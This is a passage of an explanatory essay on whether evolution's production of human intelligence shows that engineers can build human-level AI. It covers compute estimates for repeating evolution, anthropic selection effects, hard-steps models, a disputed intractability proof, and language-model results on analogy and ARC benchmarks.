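A short program can also be hard to find. A random 128-bit password is only sixteen bytes long, but nobody could guess it. Natural selection could produce the human brain step by step because it preserved changes that helped their bearers reproduce, and later changes could build on them. An engineer looking for one missing idea may not be able to work in steps if half the idea does nothing.

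How much work is left also depends on how much an animal's genome builds in before the animal starts to learn. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that the genome builds in a great deal. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, colts walk within hours, and squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months. They don't have time to learn all this from nothing, so Zador infers that much of it comes from wiring that evolution has shaped.

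The genome can't specify that wiring connection by connection. Zador assumes that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a complete list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 460,000 gigabytes. The genome holds less than one gigabyte, so it must contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit a genomic bottleneck. It is partly encouraging for engineers, because the rules for an ape's brain fit into less space than the parameters of a large AI model. But selection refined those rules over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody can yet work them out from the genome.

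If a simple rule for learning by trial and error produces most of what a squirrel can do, someone who discovered that rule might be almost finished, as Sutton's remark about squirrels suggests. But if Zador is right and squirrels learn quickly because they inherit wiring suited to branches, distances and their own bodies, understanding a squirrel is an enormous task. What evolution added in humans may then be small only compared with what it had already built.

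However, engineers may not need to reproduce most of what a squirrel or an ape inherits. A machine that proves theorems doesn't need a sense of balance. Evolution also had to enlarge a working brain little by little, whereas engineers can train a bigger network from scratch, so a change that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. Patel pointed out to Sutton that AI systems could solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can, but couldn't keep learning, as all mammals can. So machines aren't acquiring abilities in the order animals did. An engineer whose machine never resembles an ape can't use the distance from ape to human to judge how much work remains.

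## Does evolution's success show that engineers can succeed?

According to the evolutionary argument, engineers can build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. The argument depends only on evolution's success and some reason to think that engineers can match it, not on how closely a machine resembles an ape.

Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He thought the intelligent animals that evolution has produced should similarly give engineers "great confidence" that they will soon succeed. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce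 human-level AI before long.

Few scientists would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two reasons for accepting it. One reason, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, is that evolution's success shows the problem isn't terribly difficult. If a blind search found a design for a human mind, such designs can't be very rare or well hidden, and clever people should find one by some method. The other, which they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is that engineers could repeat what evolution did. They could write programs that vary at random, test them, and let the best ones produce the next generation, until one is as intelligent as a person.

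The argument from problem difficulty assumes that whatever wasn't hard for evolution won't be extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this assumption has to come from outside evolution. The record of engineering is mixed. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as human achievements that evolution could hardly match. But no engineer can build a machine that feeds, repairs and copies itself as a housefly does. Someone who trusts engineers enough to discount this failure hardly needs the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even the problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

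The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends much less on engineers' ingenuity. Its critical premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection as human ancestors went through. We can check this premise with arithmetic.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to replicate evolution by counting neurons. They consider only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Most of the world's neurons belong to small animals. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴. This estimate is high, since many insects have only a few thousand neurons. They multiply it by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans barely affect the total, because there were fewer than ten million of them before farming.

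The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of the neuron's life. A model that reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically takes about 1.2 million, and one that also divides the cell into many compartments may take 10¹⁰. At the cheap end, a model that treats whole groups of neurons as units may need only about 1 FLOP per second for each neuron. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. Multiplying these figures gives

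10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too small, because it would mean simulating each neuron with one operation every thousand seconds.

The apparent slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's next claim, that even a century of progress at the current rate wouldn't provide enough computing power. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, which would just about reach the 10³¹ they print. Reaching the corrected figure of 10³⁴ would take roughly another twenty years, so the corrected figure supports their conclusion better than their own does.

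These figures are rates. An engineer could use a slower computer for longer, so total computation is a better basis for comparison. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Cotra (2020) made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that the typical animal since neurons evolved was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm with some 7,500 connections between its neurons. If each worm's nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second and 10²¹ worms are alive at a time, together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is close to the low end of the corrected range, although Shulman and Bostrom counted insects rather than worms.

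Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to cap the total using the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP by converting energy into computation at the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a whole human body. They call these upper bounds, but that is too strong. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, 600 million years of sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their much lower figures must assume that living things used very little of this energy to process information. The figures are a useful check on Cotra's, but a different assumption about energy would change them a great deal.

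For comparison, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI. Developers often don't publish such figures, so newer models may have used more. When Epoch AI infers a model's training computation from its test scores, it is typically off by a factor of about two, which hardly matters for gaps this large.

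| Computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Largest known training run (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Estimates from solar energy (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, with Shulman and Bostrom's cheapest neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| The same, with their most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

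Cotra's figure for evolution's computation is about 200 trillion times that of the largest known training run. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach Cotra's figure in about twenty years, but the growth almost certainly can't continue at that pace, because much of it came from companies spending more money each year.

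### What engineers could leave out

A simulated evolution wouldn't have to include most of what happened on Earth. Computers run on electricity, so nobody would need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Natural selection favoured intelligence only where its benefits outweighed the extra food and slower growth it required, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. An engineer could let programs reproduce based only on their scores in intelligence tests. The programs also wouldn't need the selection that, on Earth, shaped immune systems and removed harmful mutations. When a species reached a design that no small change could improve, it could get stuck, whereas an engineer would notice and make the tests easier or the changes larger.

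Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than a search for intelligence requires, since their size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed. A well-designed test would also measure ability much more reliably than survival does, and might take minutes rather than a lifetime.

Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much all this would reduce the computation needed. They suggest that it might be by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. Repeating evolution would still take far too much computation after a reduction of 5 factors of ten, but 25 would shrink even the largest estimate in the table to about the size of the Grok 4 run. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the reduction, which nobody knows.

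Cotra tries to estimate, from what engineers have already built, how much less computation they need than natural selection. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her estimate, the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. AlphaStar's greater ability is good evidence that engineers can be much more efficient at particular tasks. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaStar can only play StarCraft II, and its designers first trained it on records of games that people had played.

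Engineers have also kept improving their methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports that better methods have made each unit of computation about three times as effective every year. Cotra had expected it to become about 30 per cent more effective a year. Over five years, her rate would multiply effectiveness by about 4, while the reported rate would multiply it by about 240. Her estimates of the computation required assume the methods of 2020, so the true requirement may have fallen considerably since then.

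But the estimates leave out the computation engineers would need to simulate the animals' environment, a concern the forecaster Nuño Sempere raised in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates ranging from 10⁴⁵ FLOP for one way of simulating the whole Earth to 10⁶⁰ for simulating it molecule by molecule. A commenter on Sempere's post replied that the programs might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom agree that copying nature closely is unlikely to be the best way to evolve abstract reasoning. This seems right, since most of the molecules on Earth made no difference to whether a clever animal did better than a stupid one. But nobody has shown how simple an environment can be while still favouring general intelligence.

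Cotra concludes that there is about a 10 per cent chance that more than evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be necessary, even with the methods of 2020. She would find an estimate of 25 per cent understandable, but not 50. She thinks the real requirement is probably much lower. Her lowest estimate starts from the computation in one human brain up to the age of 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by about a thousand because machines learn less efficiently. Evolution used about 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one lifetime, and where the requirement falls between the two depends largely on how much of evolution's work engineers have to repeat. If squirrels and people learn quickly because of what their genes build in, as Zador argues, one lifetime's computation is a misleadingly low starting point.

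### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

All these estimates assume that evolution on Earth is a fair guide to how much searching it takes to produce a human mind. Both versions of the argument depend on this premise, which Shulman and Bostrom state as the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve. In one possibility they consider, simple nervous systems can improve by small steps until they reach human intelligence, and this happens on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces a mind like ours.

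Whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, anyone who looks at the history of their own planet will find that it evolved there, because planets where it didn't evolve have no one to look. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it means that human existence may be poor evidence that human intelligence is easy to produce. A lottery winner who knew of no other players would make the same mistake if she concluded that most tickets win.

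Shulman illustrates the problem with sonar. Bats and dolphins find their way by echoes, and if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it. Its existence here is therefore good evidence that it isn't that hard to evolve. We can't reason the same way about our own intelligence, because if it hadn't evolved, we wouldn't be here to notice. Moravec's comparison of intelligence with flight has the same weakness, since people would exist whether or not birds did. Flight also evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, while human-level intelligence, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once.

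### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main proposals with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

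According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 1 in 100. After you see the number, heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

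Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing a low room number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

| | Heads, before you see the number | Heads, after you see it |
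|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| With Self-Indication | 1% | 50% |

The reasoning in the coin example also applies to evolution. If intelligence is easy to evolve, many planets have observers, and if it is hard, very few do. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved favours neither possibility, because every such being finds that it evolved. More detailed facts about the Earth can still be informative, as the room number was.

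Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy rather than hard to evolve by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists had evidence making hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, a believer in the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars to win a cent that intelligence isn't so hard to evolve. They add that if intelligence were extremely easy to evolve, it would usually appear early in a planet's history, and aliens might have settled the Earth before humans evolved. Observers exactly like us would then be rarer, so the assumption favours a middling difficulty over extreme ease.

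This would rescue the evolutionary argument, but Self-Indication has a serious drawback. Under it, anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. It is hard to trust a principle that settles questions in cosmology and biology with almost no evidence, although its supporters have reasons for it from other puzzles. Someone who would rather rely on evidence should ask what we can infer from the history of life on Earth under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

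### Octopuses and crows

The observation selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved once, in our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. The independent evolution of an ability in other animals is therefore much better evidence that the ability is easy to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual signals and tool use. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and the one that led to elephants about 100 million years ago. Crows can make tools, such as a hook bent from a wire. Evolution therefore produced learning, memory and tool use from simple nervous systems several times, and it is very unlikely that each case took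 extraordinary luck.

All these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, and it may have been luck that neurons evolved at all. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An obscure gene might have been just as important for intelligence. If so, observers would always find that their ancestors had it, however unlikely it was to evolve.

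No octopus or crow has come close to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same explanation that Zhu gives for language, that the first species to get so far prevents a second from doing so. This is plausible, but it only removes a reason to think the last stage of evolving human intelligence was hard, without showing that it was easy. Neanderthals aren't an independent second case, because they inherited most of their abilities from an ancestor they shared with us.

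Crows and octopuses may also be clever in ways that lead nowhere near human intelligence. Similarly, a chess program can beat any person at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general thinker by making it bigger.

How reassuring this is depends on what makes people different from other animals. If humans just have more information capacity, as Cantlon and Piantadosi argue, then other lineages have independently evolved much of what human intelligence requires, and the rest would be more capacity. If Penn and his co-authors are right, the decisive step was a system for comparing relations, which no crow or octopus has. The convergent examples would then show that engineers can probably build something like a crow's mind, but not whether they can go further.

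### The timing of rare steps

When humans appeared is also evidence. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the warming Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Humans therefore appeared about four fifths of the way through the available time.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our late arrival in Earth's habitable period makes intelligence look rare. The time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligence could be much shorter than the life of a planet, much longer, or about the same. Carter thought a close match unlikely, because he saw no reason for biology and the physics of stars to run on the same timescale. A much shorter time doesn't fit our late arrival, but a much longer one does, because the few planets that produce observers must do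 so before they become uninhabitable, and will often need most of that time.

The economist Robin Hanson uses lock-picking as an analogy for what such planets look like. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare successes, the two easy locks take roughly their usual times, but the three hard ones all take about the same time, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about that long in a successful attempt. We can therefore use a success to estimate roughly how many locks were hard, but not how hard they were.

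Carter's model assumes that evolution must complete a series of "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available on a planet. If there are n such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Doubling the time therefore doubles the chance if there is one hard step and quadruples it if there are two. Among planets that complete all n steps in time, the share that finish within the first fraction x of the available time is xⁿ.

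For the Earth, x is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80 per cent of successful planets would have finished this early. With seven steps the figure is 21 per cent, with twenty about 1 per cent, and with a hundred about 1 in 5 billion. If this model is right, the history of the Earth can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps, but a handful is quite possible.

The model also limits how many hard steps could have been recent. Suppose there were seven, and the last was the origin of human intelligence. The other six would be spread at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last six million years, since the split from chimpanzees, is about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that the human line has very probably passed at most one hard step since the split.

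This counts strongly against theories in which human intelligence took a long run of astronomically lucky mutations. But it leaves room for one such mutation, which would be enough to undermine the evolutionary argument. A single mutation for Merge, for example, could be arbitrarily improbable and still fit the timetable. Carter himself thought that a final breakthrough in the brain's development might be one of the hard steps.

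Some kinds of bad luck would not show up in the timing. Suppose that on nearly every planet, animals quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can't develop into a human-like one, and then occupy every habitat. Intelligence would be very rare, but the few planets that happened to start with a better type would have an ordinary-looking history.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether we need any hard steps to explain Earth's history. Carter assumed that if intelligence were easy to evolve, nothing in particular would have delayed it. Mills and colleagues argue that for most of Earth's history, its surface was unfit for humans and perhaps also for earlier stages such as complex cells and animals. Animals that breathe oxygen, for example, couldn't exist until other organisms had spent hundreds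 of millions of years adding it to the air. On this account, each stage evolved fairly reliably once conditions allowed, and humans evolved late because the conditions they needed arose late.

Mills and colleagues also challenge the usual way of identifying hard steps. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for changes that seem to have evolved only once, such as the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. *Homo sapiens* is on all eight of the published lists that Mills and colleagues compare. But such a change may not have been improbable. For example, other lineages might have made the same change and then died out.

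Mills and colleagues offer an alternative to Carter's model, though they don't claim to have refuted it. Geologists can test the alternative by finding out when conditions became suitable for each stage and how soon the stage followed. If Mills and colleagues are right, the late arrival of humans is no longer a reason to think that intelligence is hard to evolve. The delays would also be irrelevant to AI, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen levels to rise. Even then, we wouldn't have much evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because we would know of only one planet where it followed suitable conditions.

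The selection effect also weakens the estimate of how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil asks whether the computation that evolution performed on Earth is an upper limit on what engineers would need. If only one planet in a thousand like ours produces intelligence, engineers who simulated a single planet would probably fail, and would need about a thousand times as much computation to have a good chance. Ahuja and Schmidt put the possible correction at up to a factor of a million, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ FLOP to as much as 10⁴⁷. In the extreme case where only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence, repeating evolution would be impossible in practice.

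### A claimed proof that learning can't work

Some cognitive scientists believe they can show that engineers' most popular method must fail. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Roughly, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. They infer that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

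The proof concerns learning from examples. A learner receives many samples of situations and what people did in them. It has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to new situations as a person might. The program only has to do slightly better than chance, and the learner may fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this task is intractable.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues relies on a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable. You are given strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and told that either a short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to work out which is true. A good enough general learner would make this easy. You would give it the labelled strings and test the program it found on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first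 case would be true; otherwise, the second would be. Since the puzzle is thought to have no efficient solution, they conclude that no such learner can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replies that the proof assumes too much, because it works only if the learner has to cope with any data, including strings labelled by a rule designed to be undiscoverable. Human behaviour has more structure than that. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they see are full of edges, surfaces and objects. A learner might therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on the strings without contradiction.

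Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if valid, would also rule out something computers already do. The mathematics stays the same if you replace "human-like cognition" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that computers can't learn to recognise those objects, but they have been doing it since 2012. They succeed partly because of their inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that a learning method tends to find first. The networks that became good at photographs first detect small local features, which suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data.

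A successful proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. One might try to repair the existing proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, so human behaviour includes the undiscoverable rules after all. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and use pen and paper for complicated procedures, and a learner that sees the written steps has an easier task. Some human behaviour is impossible to learn from examples, such as the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key, but a machine doesn't have to predict that output to be called intelligent.

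A short report in the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) states the theorem more cautiously than the original paper's abstract does, saying that learning human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether suitable assumptions exist, which is what AI researchers are trying to find out. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that they will succeed.

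Evolution isn't a direct counterexample to van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because it didn't learn from examples of human behaviour. But it was a physical process with limited time and resources, and it produced human minds. Anyone who claims that no realistic process could do so has to say that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. The observation selection effect makes that a possible answer, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it.

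### Copying a lucky design

The evolutionary argument is strongest as an argument that human-level intelligence is possible. A human brain is a physical object that grows from a single cell and runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a system with human intelligence. The selection effect doesn't weaken this conclusion, because one example is enough, however lucky it was. But this shows only that brains can be intelligent. To conclude that computers can be too, we have to assume that a computer can do whatever makes a brain intelligent, as Deutsch and most AI researchers believe.

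Evolution's success also puts a loose upper limit on how hard general AI is to build. If the Earth is a fairly typical living planet, a search about as large as its evolution should be enough, and engineers who avoid nature's inefficiencies should need much less. Independent evolution in octopuses and crows makes this reasonably convincing for the abilities that people share with other animals. The limit is much less secure for whatever is unique to people, because the only example comes from our own ancestors.

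But engineers are in a better position than evolution was, even if human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke. A long random password is practically impossible to guess but easy to copy from a note. Engineers have living brains to study and an enormous record of what people have said and done, neither of which existed when evolution began. How hard it is to copy a mind from such evidence has little to do with how hard it was for evolution to produce one. Chalmers's "before long" therefore has to rest on the progress engineers are making, because the history of life contains no evidence about how quickly people can copy a mind.

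## What today's AI systems show about the rival theories

Large language models learn from text people have written, and they now do several things that researchers once thought only humans could do, so they offer a test of the rival theories. Their designers didn't build in a grammar or a module for analogy, and the models didn't grow up among people who pointed things out to them. If they can still compare relations or follow nested clauses, a learner doesn't have to start with built-in machinery for either.

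The test is imperfect because models learn from text full of analogies that people have already drawn, while human ancestors had nothing to read. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call the models' skill at analogy "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". They deny that a language model can stand in for human evolution or for a developing child. A model's success shows what a network can learn from people, so it is weaker evidence of what a bigger ape brain could have managed alone. Failures are ambiguous too, since they may come from poor counting or vision rather than poor reasoning, much as pigeons failed matching tasks because of how experimenters had trained them.

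### Analogies made of letters and digits

Fourteen years after *Darwin's mistake*, its co-author Keith Holyoak and two colleagues tested GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using more than 400 billion tokens of text.

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and students two kinds of problem. One kind used strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. Harder versions reversed the second string or put an x between its letters. The other kind was a grid of digits with the last cell empty, such as 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. Webb's team invented the digit grids for the study, so GPT-3 couldn't have seen them before. GPT-3 scored higher than the average student on both kinds of problem, and it tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students did.

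GPT-3 did worse than students at recognising that two stories with different characters had the same causes and effects. It also struggled to use analogies to solve physical problems. In one test, researchers gave it a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, then asked it how to get gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach. It correctly matched parts of the story to parts of the problem, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense.

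Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that these methods couldn't show that GPT-3 was reasoning about new kinds of problems. They shuffled the alphabet and found the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then gave several hundred people and three GPT models altered versions of the original tests. Someone who understands the rule should do about as well on these as on the originals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and GPT-4.

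| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, averaged over normal, shuffled and invented alphabets | 75 | 45 |
| Digit grids, last cell empty | 72 | 81 |
| Digit grids, any cell empty | 77 | 48 |
| Digit grids with symbols instead of digits | 70 | 79 |

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) blamed the shuffled-alphabet results on counting. To find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models did badly. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run short programs, it used them to look up the positions and did about as well as people. This is a good defence of the letter-string results, but it doesn't explain the digit-grid results. Moving the blank adds no counting, and GPT-4 could correctly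 say where the blank was. Perhaps an earlier blank is harder than one at the end for a system trained to continue text, because the system has to work backwards from what follows.

### Right answers from unintended rules

These early models answered almost immediately. Later "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer, and they do much better. Researchers often test them on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, such as removing the top and bottom objects. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience, and ARC is meant to measure this. Leading models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, known as ARC-AGI-1.

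A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to state their rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 got 77 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for people. But in a version of the test where o3 could also run programs, about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended. The figure for people was about 7 per cent, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the rules for people's correct grids.

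Many of the unintended rules relied on the format of the puzzles, which the models received as tables of numbers, with a number for every colour. For the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule fits all the examples, but a person looking at coloured shapes is unlikely to think of it. People saw pictures, and they might have used similar shortcuts if they had seen only numbers. When the models saw pictures, o3's score fell to 6 per cent, or 29 per cent if it could run programs. Even then it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles, so it evidently understood some rules that it couldn't apply. A machine that grasps relations can fail a test because of poor vision, just as an ape might fail one because of poor memory.

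A stricter test is whether a model can use a rule in more than one way. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models to write a program for a puzzle's rule, recognise examples that break it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. Three of the models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 84 and 89 per cent on ordinary ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each of the five models passed every part of the stricter test on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of a set of 50 new ones.

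Some of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a solver with an independent 85 per cent chance on each of five tasks would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The researchers also mostly ran the models at low effort and have not properly measured how people would do. The near-total failure on new puzzles is harder to dismiss, because the same models produced correct grids for many of them.

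Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best of eight freely downloadable models solved 63 per cent of the grids, but it solved all ten on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If its correct answers had been spread at random, that second figure would have been about 1 per cent. The model therefore understood some puzzles thoroughly and others only in part. It scored lowest on counting, "same or different" and putting things in order, which are also among the tasks that comparative psychologists argue about in apes. This overlap could be a coincidence, since these models are smaller than the leading ones and language models may fail for reasons unrelated to why apes do.

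The puzzles in Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), *ARCANA*, require more distant analogies. A grid may represent ice that melts when hot water touches it, or rings that slide down a column until they get stuck. Chen and colleagues report that undergraduates solved these puzzles reliably and that models did worse. But some of the analogies are far-fetched, and only one of six students solved a puzzle based on Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

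### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-2 makes the grids harder by combining more rules. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive environments. Nobody tells the player the goal or the controls, so the player has to experiment, work out what matters and then plan. People can solve every environment. At the launch, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's newest model, both from the same day in September.

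The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context, the text it can draw on at any moment.

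Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compare this general problem to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because a model without its tools doesn't behave as it would in use. But both scores are useful for the question of human uniqueness. Changing the harness resembles giving an ape a display of the symbols it has already touched. If a model does much better once software helps it keep track, many of its earlier failures probably weren't failures to work out the rules. That would fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory. A company that designs its own harness, however, may also build in some knowledge of what helps on the test.

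Even a perfect score would show only that a system can learn unfamiliar games of this sort. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is general AI.

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) tested something closer to everyday learning: whether a solver who has learned how causes are arranged in one setting can use that knowledge in another. It found that people used what they had learned as early as their first moves in the new setting. The AI models benefited only after some experience of the new setting, or not at all. This weakness is subtler than failing to see an analogy, because the models could sometimes use the structure they had learned, but not to decide where to look first.

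### Mathematics that nobody had written down

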